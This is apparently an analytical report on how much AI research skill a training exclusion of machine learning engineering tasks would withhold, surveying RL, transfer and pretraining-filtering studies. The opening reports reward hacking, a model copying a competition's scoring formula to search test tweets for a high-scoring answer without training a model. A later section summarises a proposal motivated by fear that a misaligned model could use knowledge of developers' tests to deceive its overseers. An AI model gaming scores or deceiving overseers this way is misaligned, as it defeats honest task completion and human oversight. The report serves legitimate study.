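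Reward hacking can still occur. In a competition to find the phrase that conveys a tweet's sentiment, one model copied the scoring formula into its program and used it to search the test tweets for a high-scoring phrase, instead of training a model.

With both changes, the 3B model outscored Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024 running in AIDE, by an average of 22% over 12 competitions. It did better on eight, and on a ninth Claude never produced a valid submission. Results varied widely between competitions. The 3B model's error was 72% lower than Claude's at identifying plant leaves, but it scored about 35% worse at matching patent phrases.

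The 22% in this comparison does not measure the effect of an exclusion, which would withhold a general skill that carries over to new tasks. Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the 3B model for each of the 12 competitions, for one to three days on eight GPUs. They chose competitions for which the model could already produce a valid submission, and they took the reward from the benchmark's own grader. Each result is the best of 128 final attempts on the competition the copy had trained on. An earlier version of the paper (Yang and colleagues, 2025) left training one agent on many tasks, and testing whether it improves at new ones, to future work. The results do suggest that anyone with a model's weights, a verifier and a few hundred GPU-hours can greatly improve the model on one particular problem, whatever its developer left out of training.

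### Larger runs in 2026

Another way to cut the cost is to train on single steps. The developer gives the model a half-finished solution, asks for the next change, runs the new program once and scores the result. ML-Agent, which Liu, Chai and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, combines this kind of reinforcement learning with multi-step demonstrations.

Cai and colleagues, who include some of ML-Agent's developers, turn every program the model writes into a new training task, which is to debug the program if it crashed or improve it if it worked. They prioritize starting points where the model's results vary and can still improve, so that fewer groups of attempts end in a tie. They trained a 30B Qwen3 model on 134 MLE-Dojo competitions, after removing those that also appear in MLE-bench. Its medal rate on Lite rose from 27.3% to 51.5%, averaged over three tests.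 The trained model needed about 4 steps to reach its first valid submission, compared with 18 before. With ordinary GRPO and the same number of updates, the medal rate reached about 35%.

In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), a team at the company Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University built a much larger collection of 5,758 tasks, fine-tuned models on successful solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. A 35B model improved from 39.4% to 60.6%, and a 30B model from about 35% to 53%.

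Du and colleagues reported the largest gain so far in their October paper. Their model, MLExpert, also has 35 billion weights. It learned first from demonstrations of general coding and tool use, then from demonstrations of machine learning work by larger models, and finally by reinforcement learning. In the last stage, the developers rewarded the model each time an experiment finished, without waiting for the end of a 12-hour rollout. This reduced the share of time spent waiting from 88% to 39%. The medal rate rose from 37.9% to 72.7%, equal to Kimi K3's in the same scaffold and one medal below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

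| Run | Starting model | Machine learning tasks | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3 30B | 848 synthetic | 13.6% | 27.3% | 13.6 |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen3 30B | 134 from Kaggle | 27.3% | 51.5% | 24.2 |
| *Frontis-MA1* | Qwen3 30B | Collection of 5,758 | 34.8% | 53.0% | 18.2 |
| *Frontis-MA1* | Qwen3.6 35B | Collection of 5,758 | 39.4% | 60.6% | 21.2 |
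| Du and colleagues | Qwen3.6 35B | 288 from Kaggle, plus scientific tasks | 37.9% | 72.7% | 34.8 |

The medal rates in different rows are not directly comparable, because the scaffolds, time limits and hardware differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, won medals in 31.8% of the competitions in Zhou and colleagues' tests and 60.6% in Cai and colleagues' tests. The gains are somewhat more comparable, since each group kept its own test conditions fixed. But part of MLExpert's 34.8-point gain came from general training. It scored 47.0% at the end of that stage, and machine learning practice then added 25.8 points. On these figures, excluding machine learning tasks would leave a model of this size roughly 14 to 26 points lower on Lite, or three to six medals.

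That estimate could be too low. The starting models had already been through their developer's post-training, which may have included machine learning tasks. A leading developer may also have better training methods, and these matter a great deal. When Du and colleagues used ordinary GRPO for the last stage, the medal rate fell from 62.1% to 56.1%.

Frontier models already score too high on MLE-bench Lite for it to show a large gain. GPT-5.6 Sol won medals in 17 of the 22 competitions, so further training could add at most five. Outsiders don't know how much of that score comes from machine learning environments in OpenAI's training. Measuring the effect of such training fairly would require harder tasks and a controlled comparison on a frontier model. No developer appears to have published such a measurement.

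### Gains outside Kaggle

Excluding machine learning tasks would do little to slow AI research if training on them only made models better at Kaggle competitions, so Du and colleagues also tested MLExpert on other work. In one test, models had to improve the scaffold around GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, so that it solved more problems from a mathematics contest. On contest years not used in designing the scaffolds, GPT-4.1 nano answered 23.3% of problems correctly with the scaffold from MLExpert's starting model and 43.7% with the one from MLExpert. In a second test, models revised components of machine learning algorithms, such as the order in which a language model fills in masked words. MLExpert did better than its starting model on ten of twelve tasks and worse on one. Both tests are closer to AI research than predicting a label from a spreadsheet is.

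Yu and colleagues found that skill carried over less well to unfamiliar data. In November they trained models on 80 synthetic tasks to use diagnostic tools, such as checks for badly unbalanced classes in a dataset. A run counted as a success if the agent clearly improved on the program it started with. The 35B model's success rate rose from 35.6% to 69.2% on new versions of the training tasks, but only from 31% to 48% on tasks with new data sources or prediction targets. About half of the improvement seems to have been specific to the kinds of task in the training set. These figures come from ten runs per task, so they are less noisy than a single pass through MLE-bench Lite.

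### How much of the gain other routes can recover

The recovery share is the fraction of the gain from machine learning training that a model can reach by another route:

recovery share = (score by another route − starting score) / (score after machine learning training − starting score)

A share of 0 means the other route adds nothing, and a share of 1 means it replaces the training completely.

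Zhou and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the recovery share for one route, a better scaffold. The untrained 30B model won three medals in ReAct and four in AIRA, while the trained model won six in ReAct. AIRA's recovery share is therefore (4 − 3) / (6 − 3), or one third. One medal fewer or more in AIRA would change it to zero or two thirds. For the 14B model, training added only one medal in ReAct, and the calculation gives absurd shares of 200% for AIDE and −200% for AIRA. The recovery share is informative only when the gain from training is much larger than the noise.

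A developer can also combine a better scaffold with training. Within the AIRA scaffold, the 30B model won four medals before training and six after, so excluding machine learning tasks from training would still have meant two fewer medals.

MLExpert allows a more reliable estimate because its total gain is larger and Du and colleagues tested every stage three times. General coding and tool-use demonstrations raised the medal rate from 37.9% to 47.0%, a recovery share of 26%. The errors reported for the three scores imply that this share has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The general stage was a single pass through recorded demonstrations, so a developer that also used reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks might recover more of the gain.

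Fine-tuning on the machine learning demonstrations then raised the medal rate to 62.1%. An exclusion rule that covered only reinforcement learning would let a developer keep this stage, and the recovery share would be 70%, with a standard error of about 8 points. To withhold most of the gain, the rule would also have to exclude machine learning demonstrations from fine-tuning, including those recorded from another company's model. Du and colleagues used only 636 demonstrations, about a third of them from scientific tasks.

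## What the model already knows from pretraining

Excluding machine learning engineering tasks from reinforcement learning removes practice at them, but pretraining has already exposed the model to machine learning papers, the documentation of libraries such as PyTorch, and public code that trains models. Learning to predict the next line of a training script teaches a model a good deal about what such scripts do. MLExpert's starting model won medals in more than a third of the easy MLE-bench competitions, though earlier post-training may have helped.

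The effect of excluding machine learning engineering tasks therefore depends on what reinforcement learning on them would have added to the model's knowledge from pretraining. Some researchers think reinforcement learning mainly makes a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally, while others think it can teach the model new abilities.

### The case for eliciting

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, then

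pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

A model that solves a problem on average once in 50 attempts has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of 99%. If training raises its success rate to 50%, pass@1 rises by 48 points but pass@256 hardly changes, because the model could already solve the problem. If the success rate had started at zero, both would have risen. A gain in pass@k at large k is therefore evidence that training taught the model something new.

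*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual problems, using models of up to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem (pass@1). With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32B starting model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

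Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The pattern was the same on coding problems, where a model can hardly pass the unit tests by chance. Yue and colleagues also read the starting model's solutions to 25 math problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of them.

Later studies mostly agree. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models on physics and mathematics. It counted a problem as newly solvable if the starting model had finished eight attempts and got them all wrong. This test is generous because eight attempts is few, yet such problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to any score. The rest of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or being right more often. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reported that fixing the first two tokens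 of a pretrained model's answer, without further training, could bring it close to the version trained with reinforcement learning.

### The case for teaching

The clearest counterexample uses puzzles that no model could have read about. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for an old computer game about sorting robots and wrote new puzzles. A 4B model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary pass-or-fail training achieved nothing, because every rollout failed. So the researchers first rewarded the model for the share of tests its program passed, until it occasionally came close, and then switched to pass or fail. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

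SandMLE's partial credit works much like this warm-up, so reinforcement learning might also teach models new abilities in machine learning. However, when Sun and colleagues tested a second family of problems, simulations of bouncing balls, the trained models coped with harder and recombined versions but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

Agents may also gain more from reinforcement learning than models that answer in one go, because each step can use what the last one revealed. Yue and colleagues had left this possibility open. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* by training a 7B model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model could solve 81 within 64 attempts, compared with 77 before training. It gained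 five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least five of six changes would be gains about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence. On 100 mathematics problems that were not part of the training, the model gained three and lost three, which gives an idea of how much such counts vary by chance.

Demonstrations seem to teach a model something new more dependably than reinforcement learning alone. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered average pass@256 by about half a point. They then had the model learn from a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems, at or just beyond the edge of its ability, before each round of training. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points above the starting models'. Yue and colleagues also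 found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems at every k, unlike one trained by reinforcement learning alone.

Nearly all these models are small. The exception is *Ring-Zero* (2026), a reinforcement learning run on a trillion-parameter model. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The developers interpret the early rise as the model discovering patterns it had learned in pretraining but had not been using.

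### Why both sides can be right

None of these researchers knew exactly what was in their models' pretraining data. For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) therefore created all the pretraining data themselves. They trained models with 100 million weights on arithmetic word problems that take 2 to 10 steps, then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths.

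On problems of 2 to 10 steps, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on longer ones. So reinforcement learning made the model more reliable at what pretraining had covered well, and taught it something new just beyond that. This would explain why studies of school mathematics and ordinary coding find that reinforcement learning mostly elicits abilities the model already has, while studies of invented puzzles find that it teaches new ones.

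In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes measuring, before training, how often the model produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each component skill separately. The table applies these measurements to an exclusion rule. Qu's experiments used synthetic tasks, so the machine learning examples are guesses.

| Starting model | Effect of reinforcement learning | What an exclusion would withhold | Possible example |
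|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes completes the task | Success becomes more frequent | Reliability | Training a classifier for a Kaggle competition |
| Has the skills but almost never combines them | The model can learn the combination, if partial credit or demonstrations lead to some successes | A new ability | A research project in which each experiment depends on the last |
| Lacks some of the skills | Little, until other training supplies them | Little | Repairing a training run on chips with no public documentation |

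### What this means for an exclusion rule

Most of the machine learning engineering in current training sets probably belongs in the first row, because public text covers it thoroughly and the starting models already win some medals. The training studies can't confirm this, because the medal rates for SandMLE, AceGRPO and MLExpert come from only one to three attempts at each competition. Those rates are close to pass@1, and the starting models might have won many of the trained models' medals if given a hundred attempts.

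If reinforcement learning mainly elicits abilities the model already has, excluding machine learning engineering tasks leaves the ability in place, but using it takes more computation. For example, an agent that succeeds in 10% of its attempts without this training and 50% with it would need an average of ten attempts per success instead of two, and so about five times as much computation. The agent could often recognise its successes by scoring each attempt on labelled data it has set aside, so repeated attempts at run time are a practical substitute for training, at least on short tasks.

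Reliability is harder to replace on long tasks. Suppose a project has 20 steps, any of which can ruin it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of projects, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82%. If a project takes weeks on many chips, repeating it until it works may cost too much. An exclusion could therefore slow AI research noticeably even if it only made agents less reliable. But eliciting abilities a model already has tends to take little training, so anyone who holds the weights might restore much of the lost reliability.

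If reinforcement learning teaches new abilities, the exclusion is stronger, because no realistic number of attempts would make up for the missing practice. But the developer could still teach the ability through demonstrations, as with MLExpert, so a rule that allows demonstrations is weak whether or not reinforcement learning teaches new abilities.

### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer could go further and remove machine learning from the pretraining data. A 2023 forum post, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, proposed this for a different reason. Its author feared that a misaligned model could use knowledge of how developers train, test and inspect models to deceive its overseers. The crude version of the proposal would remove the machine learning papers on the largest preprint server and the main forums for AI alignment, the study of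 how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The author guessed that this would remove about 80% of the worrying material.

The post also lists drawbacks. A model that had never read alignment research would be less useful as an assistant to alignment researchers. The author proposed checking the filtered model for safety first and then fine-tuning a specialised version on the missing papers. Removing the papers might also weaken general reasoning, since some evidence suggested that training on code improves it. The author doubted that removing the alignment forums would have this effect, because they are tiny compared with a pretraining set, but was less sure about machine learning papers. A very capable model might also infer much of what was missing. One commenter thought that removing whole sites was too crude, and suggested having a language model pick out narrow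 topics to remove, such as plans for testing AIs for deception.

The proposal would not fully withhold engineering skill, because it removes papers and forum discussions but leaves code, library documentation and tutorials, from which a model probably learns more about getting a training run to work.

Experiments have since shown that filtering can work well for other subjects. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used a classifier to remove documents with dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained a model on the rest. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the model's accuracy above chance by a third. Scores on code, prose and general knowledge did not drop significantly.

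*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning could restore knowledge that had been filtered out of a model's pretraining data. The researchers removed documents related to biological threats, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a list of keywords, which removed about 8% of the main training set. The models scored near chance on the harder form of a test about such threats, with no visible loss elsewhere. The filtering remained effective even after the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over 10,000 updates, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred.

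That resistance is impressive against an attacker who can use two GPUs for a day, roughly what the fine-tuning required. But 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the number used in pretraining, and an AI company could fine-tune on many more.

Removing single tokens instead of whole documents has the strongest effect. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. A small classifier marked the medical words and phrases in each document. In the stricter of two versions, the researchers replaced these with a placeholder, so a sentence about a hospital in a news article might disappear while the rest of the article stayed. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

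The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging for using the method on much larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They lost a little ability in biology, and the researchers detected no loss in other subjects.

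### Whether filtering would work for machine learning engineering

These three experiments removed knowledge of medicine or weapons, and none removed knowledge of machine learning or code. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out AI research papers in future, but only those that describe how a model might deceive or sabotage its developers.

Facts about a virus are a good target for filtering because they are precise and appear in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering works for scientific knowledge but not for tendencies such as writing toxic text, which a model can show without any precise knowledge. Machine learning engineering involves some precise, rare knowledge, such as the settings that keep a large training run stable. But much of the work is reading error messages, rearranging arrays and finding out why a program is slow. A model learns to do these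 things from ordinary code, which a developer can't remove from the training data without ruining the model's ability to program.

The overlap also makes collateral damage more serious. When Rathi and Radford removed medicine, the neighbouring subject of biology suffered. The neighbours of machine learning are programming, statistics and scientific computing, which include the skills that developers most want to sell. A filter would have to classify borderline material, such as a tutorial on matrix multiplication, as an inspector of training tasks would, but across billions of documents. It would also select passages by subject, and Rathi and Radford point out that the passages that mention a subject are not always the ones that make a model good at it.

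Agents can also look things up. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions about biological threats well when given a passage containing the answer. An agent with a command line can open the PyTorch documentation in its sandbox, and one with web access can also find research papers. Reading documentation is no substitute for engineering experience, but a model that already programs well could probably accomplish a lot with it. Filtering would work best on a model that cannot search, but few developers would want to sell an agent with that limitation.

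Filtering the pretraining data might still make an exclusion rule more effective. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often the pretraining data showed very simple problems in an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems in both settings. When the unfamiliar setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the model failed to transfer its skill to that setting. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 steps. If machine learning behaves the same way, a filter would have to be very thorough, because later training could build on a small remnant. In a pretraining set of 10 trillion tokens, 1% is 100 billion tokens, and a large model might need far less.

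## How much skill transfers from general coding and office tasks

A developer that followed an exclusion rule would still train its agents on thousands of other tasks, most of them programming. If that training also makes agents better at machine learning engineering, the rule withholds less skill than the training studies suggest. In MLExpert, demonstrations of general coding and tool use recovered about a quarter of the model's total gain. Reinforcement learning on general tasks might recover more.

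The strongest evidence of transfer comes from Surge AI, a company that sells training data and environments to AI developers. Researchers at Fudan University and Meta, who worked with much smaller models, found that the skills an agent learns in one environment often do not transfer to others.

### Training on 1,700 coding tasks

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, October 2026) reports that Surge trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026) describes the model as built for long software projects, so it had probably already been trained heavily on coding before Surge began.

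In 1,000 of the tasks, the agent has to make a specific change to a real codebase. Hidden tests check the requested change, and other tests check that whatever worked before still works. The remaining 700 tasks give the agent a command line and ask for a finished piece of work, which a hidden verifier inspects. The reward for a codebase task is

R = 0, if any existing test now fails

R = requested checks passed / all requested checks, otherwise

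An agent that passes 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25, but one that passes all 12 and breaks one of 100 existing tests earns nothing. Command-line tasks have no existing tests to break, so their score is the fraction of requested checks passed.

The run was short: the model went through the collection about once, in 108 batches of 16 tasks with 8 rollouts per task, for a total of about 13,800. The researchers used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes each update for a whole rollout instead of token by token. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, on 64 GPUs.

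They tested the model on six benchmarks before and after. SWE-Bench Pro consists of bug reports and change requests from real codebases, DeepSWE asks for new features, and the three versions of Terminal-Bench test command-line work. SWE-Marathon asks for complete systems, such as a spreadsheet program or a C compiler. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SWE-Marathon* that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each task.

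| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

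The model improved on all six benchmarks, but several gains are small in absolute terms. On SWE-Marathon it went from one solved task to five. On Terminal-Bench 3 it went from 1 of 74 tasks to 8 of 66. The second total is smaller because the researchers left out eight tasks on which the scaffold failed. Counting those as failures would lower the second score from 12.1% to 10.8%. According to Terminal-Bench, the best models solved about 34% of the tasks when the benchmark was released in July, so the trained model was still far behind.

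Terminal-Bench 4 is a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3, so there are only five independent sets of tasks. The pooled gain across these five is 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it could explain some individual rows. Two of the starting scores come from other organisations' tests. Surge's own test of the starting model on DeepSWE gave 26.5%, compared with 31.0% on the public leaderboard, so differences in set-up can shift a score by several points.

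Skill also seems to transfer to new scaffolds. Training used a simple loop in which the agent can only run shell commands. The SWE-Marathon tests used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests used a third scaffold. The model improved by more than 14 points on both benchmarks.

### What the coding tasks taught

The starting model's failures on DeepSWE were mostly near-misses. The median of its 83 failed attempts passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, and 84% of these failures broke nothing that had worked before. The model could usually write the feature but missed a requirement or two.

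One task listed 20 requirements for a web framework. The starting model built almost everything correctly but failed 16 of 137 tests because it put two functions in the wrong place. The trained model put them where the specification required and passed all 137. In another case, the starting model tested only the form of a function that its own code already handled, while the trained model first tested the example in the specification and then several variants.

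The most interesting cases of transfer involve tasks without a reference answer. In SWE-Marathon, the agent had to write a decompressor for the Zstandard file format in a sandbox without the standard program. The trained model first wrote a compressor, used it to make test files, and checked that its decompressor recovered the originals. Surge's training set contained no compression tasks, but it often gave the model tasks with a precise specification, a hidden verifier and no reference answer. Rollouts in which the model produced its own evidence tended to receive higher rewards.

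Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" and that it already had most of the domain knowledge. They selected these cases from tasks that the model solved only after training, so the cases illustrate how it succeeded but not how often each habit mattered. The trained model's median DeepSWE attempt took 98 steps, down from 150, so it probably didn't improve simply by trying for longer.

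### How many of the solved tasks were machine learning

The important question for an exclusion rule is whether the gains extended to machine learning engineering. Surge did not publish a list of the newly solved tasks, and none of the cases it describes involves machine learning, but the benchmarks' task lists narrow the possibilities.

Five of the 20 SWE-Marathon tasks in the list that Desai and colleagues published in June are machine learning engineering. The trained model solved five tasks, including the decompressor. Surge did not have the type of GPU that another task needed, so that task counted as a failure before and after training. It was probably a machine learning task, because only those use a GPU in the June list. Surge used a slightly later version of the benchmark, but if the tasks are much the same, the trained model solved between zero and four machine learning tasks.

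*Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Shaw, 2026) lists the task names from a version of the benchmark shortly before its release. Several are evidently machine learning tasks, including ones about a fast training run in JAX (a numerical library from Google), corrupted pretraining data, and a GPU kernel. Three of the cases in Surge's study seem to match other names on the list: a web page whose layout jumps while loading, a solver for a physics equation, and the circuit design of an old games console. If these matches are right, at most five of the eight solved tasks were machine learning, and possibly none were.

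Surge also did not say whether its 1,700 training tasks included any machine learning. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, a sales page, gives "a faster training run" as an example of what agents produce in its command-line environments, so some of the 700 command-line tasks may be ones that an exclusion rule would remove. The October study is good evidence that practice at one kind of coding improves others, but it cannot show how good an agent would become at machine learning without practising it.

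### Office work that improved coding

An earlier Surge study, from August, separates training from testing more cleanly. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B, an open model with 122 billion weights, on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None was a software engineering task, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

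The net gain is about 42 tasks out of 731. Ritchie and colleagues examined all 77 tasks that the model failed before training and passed afterwards, so it must also have failed about 35 that it had previously solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a difference of 42 would be about four standard deviations from zero. The improvement on this benchmark is therefore hard to attribute to luck in testing, although the researchers did only one training run on one model.

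*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports more results from the same run. The model improved by 9.6 points on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, but by only 2.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2, a gain of two or three tasks. Performance got worse when the researchers trained the model on the same 363 tasks a second and third time. A model seems to learn what it can from a small collection of this kind quite quickly.

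Surge's explanation is that an agent repeats the same cycle in every long task. It sets a goal, acts, looks at the result, updates its picture of the situation and compares that picture with the goal. A large task contains dozens of these cycles, nested inside one another. An agent can fail by choosing the wrong subgoal, losing a fact it found, forgetting the original requirement while fixing something, or stopping before it has checked the result.

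This kind of failure looks similar in office work and programming. In a course-planning task limited to second-year courses, the starting model noticed that a statistics course was first-year but chose it anyway while fixing an overloaded semester. In a programming task, it correctly wrote a parser that preserved line breaks, then undid the change when an outdated test failed. The trained model followed the requirement in both tasks. Surge AI compares the effect to a junior engineer who spends a year planning weddings, then returns better at managing complicated projects.

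Statistics from all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks fit this account. The share of attempts in which the model ran a standard test program rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The model also reread less, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112.

But there are other possible explanations. The starting model almost never completed the office tasks, so before reinforcement learning Surge trained it to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, a stronger model. The model might have picked up Kimi's general working style from those attempts, and the researchers did not test the two stages separately. The office collection also included work with terminals and shell commands, which is closer to programming than tasks like making seating charts.

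The reward also encouraged persistence directly. A rollout that satisfied fewer than half of the verifier's criteria could still earn up to 0.4 by calling tools at least six times, using several different ones and ending normally. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model giving up less often. Whether the gain comes from persistence or skill hardly matters for an exclusion rule, because persistence also helps with machine learning engineering and any developer can reward it in other tasks.

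Surge has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells the kinds of environment it studies. Selected customers can train on a full dataset and pay only if the results improve, so Surge has a reason to build tasks that raise benchmark scores and to publicise the runs that worked best. Independent replication on another model would make the size of the effect more credible.

### Studies that found much less transfer

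In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test with five text-based environments. They trained a separate copy of a model in each environment and tested every copy in all five. The table gives the recovery share in each environment for their 7B model. The alternative route is training in another environment, and its result is the average of the four copies trained that way.

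| Environment | Before training | After training there | After training elsewhere | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 28.6 | 86.5 | 32.5 | 7% |
| Questions with a search tool | 31.2 | 46.1 | 31.1 | 0% |
| Crafting items in a game | 33.6 | 80.9 | 37.8 | 9% |
| Household chores | 26.6 | 92.0 | 25.1 | −2% |
| Moving through a grid | 67.0 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 49% |

In four of the five environments, training in the others barely helped on average, and it sometimes lowered scores. The copy trained on the grid, for example, scored about 10 at online shopping, down from 28.6. Xi and colleagues link poor transfer to differences in background knowledge and in the form of the observations and commands. The grid is the only environment that gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step, which may be why agents trained in other environments did so well on it.

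Transfer between easy and hard tasks in one environment was much stronger. The 7B model solved 17.4% of the hard shopping tasks before training, 77.5% after training only on easy ones, and 81.4% after training on hard ones. Training on easy tasks gave 94% of the gain from training on hard ones. If the same holds for machine learning tasks, an exclusion rule that removes every difficult task but leaves simple Kaggle competitions in the collection could withhold very little skill.

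In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied which properties of a training environment make the skills learned there transfer to other environments. They trained an 8B model in one of four environments at a time and tested it in the other three. In their preliminary experiments, as training continued, the model's scores rose in the training environment but fell in the unseen ones.

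Transfer was better from tasks that gave the agent more information to process at each step, and from tasks where a long sequence of actions was harder to plan. Realism mattered less. Practice at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped the model more with simulated laboratory work than practice at household chores did, although the chores are much more like the laboratory tasks.

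Four environments are too few to establish a general law. Liu and colleagues tested the first property directly by adding irrelevant details to the observations, and transfer improved. They didn't run an equivalent test for planning. Still, the Sokoban result suggests that the tasks that best prepare an agent for machine learning may not look like machine learning, which is a problem for a rule that excludes tasks by subject matter. A developer could replace the excluded tasks with long, cluttered tasks from other fields and still comply fully with the rule.

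Liu and colleagues also found that when a model had learned from demonstrations in an environment, its score there stayed stable during later reinforcement learning elsewhere. Its score fell in environments that the demonstrations had not covered. If machine learning follows the same pattern, a rule that permits demonstrations would let a model keep the skill through months of training on other tasks, while a rule that also excludes demonstrations might cause it to lose some of the skill.

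*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches an agent when to use and how to combine skills it already has from pretraining and demonstrations. This account could fit both sets of results. The researchers removed poor environments from an existing collection and added rewards for good behaviour during the rollout. With fewer than 30% of the environments, the average gain roughly doubled on one command-line benchmark and grew by 30% on another.

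On this account, transfer should be good when the new task requires the same decisions and the model already has the necessary skills, and poor otherwise. A small model that has never seen a game's commands has few relevant skills to combine, whereas a large model that has read millions of Python files can apply better habits throughout its Python work. The hypothesis is plausible, but a higher benchmark score after filtering supports it only indirectly, because better verifiers would raise scores under most theories.

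Several factors favour transfer to machine learning engineering. Agents use the same command line, editor and programming language for it as for fixing bugs, which largely removes the change of interface that caused problems for Xi and colleagues' models. Frontier models are also far larger than 8 billion parameters, and developers train them on many environments together, which Xi and colleagues found gave better overall results than training in one.

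### Skills that coding practice may not teach

Debugging, checking one's own work and continuing after a failure probably transfer well. Desai and colleagues report that agents often fail on SWE-Marathon because they check their work poorly, declare a task impossible or stop too early. An agent with these faults will fail at machine learning tasks too. Part of the gain in the machine learning studies was this kind of reliability, such as how quickly the model trained with AceGRPO reached a valid submission.

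Ordinary coding gives an agent much less practice at interpreting noisy results than machine learning engineering does. A unit test normally gives the same result each time, so an agent learns that a higher score means progress. Suppose an agent changes an image classifier and its accuracy on 1,000 held-out photographs rises from 91.0% to 91.5%. The standard error of each figure is about 0.9 points, so the change may have done nothing. An agent that keeps every apparent improvement will add useless complexity and may end up with a model that works well only on those photographs.

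Managing a computing budget is another weak point. When tests take seconds, running them after every edit makes sense, and Surge's training rewards agents that check often. If each check means training a model for an hour and the agent has ten hours, the same habit wastes most of the budget. The agent has to try ideas on a small sample first, stop bad runs early, and leave enough time for the final run.

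Agents may also get little practice at choosing experiments. Surge wrote its codebase tasks so that every requirement appears in the specification and has at least one check. A research task may specify only the result, such as a lower error, and leave the agent to decide what to try, so skill at tracking listed requirements is of limited help.

The five machine learning tasks in SWE-Marathon illustrate how uneven the effect could be. The last two columns are judgments based on the task descriptions.

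| Task | Where general coding practice should help | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
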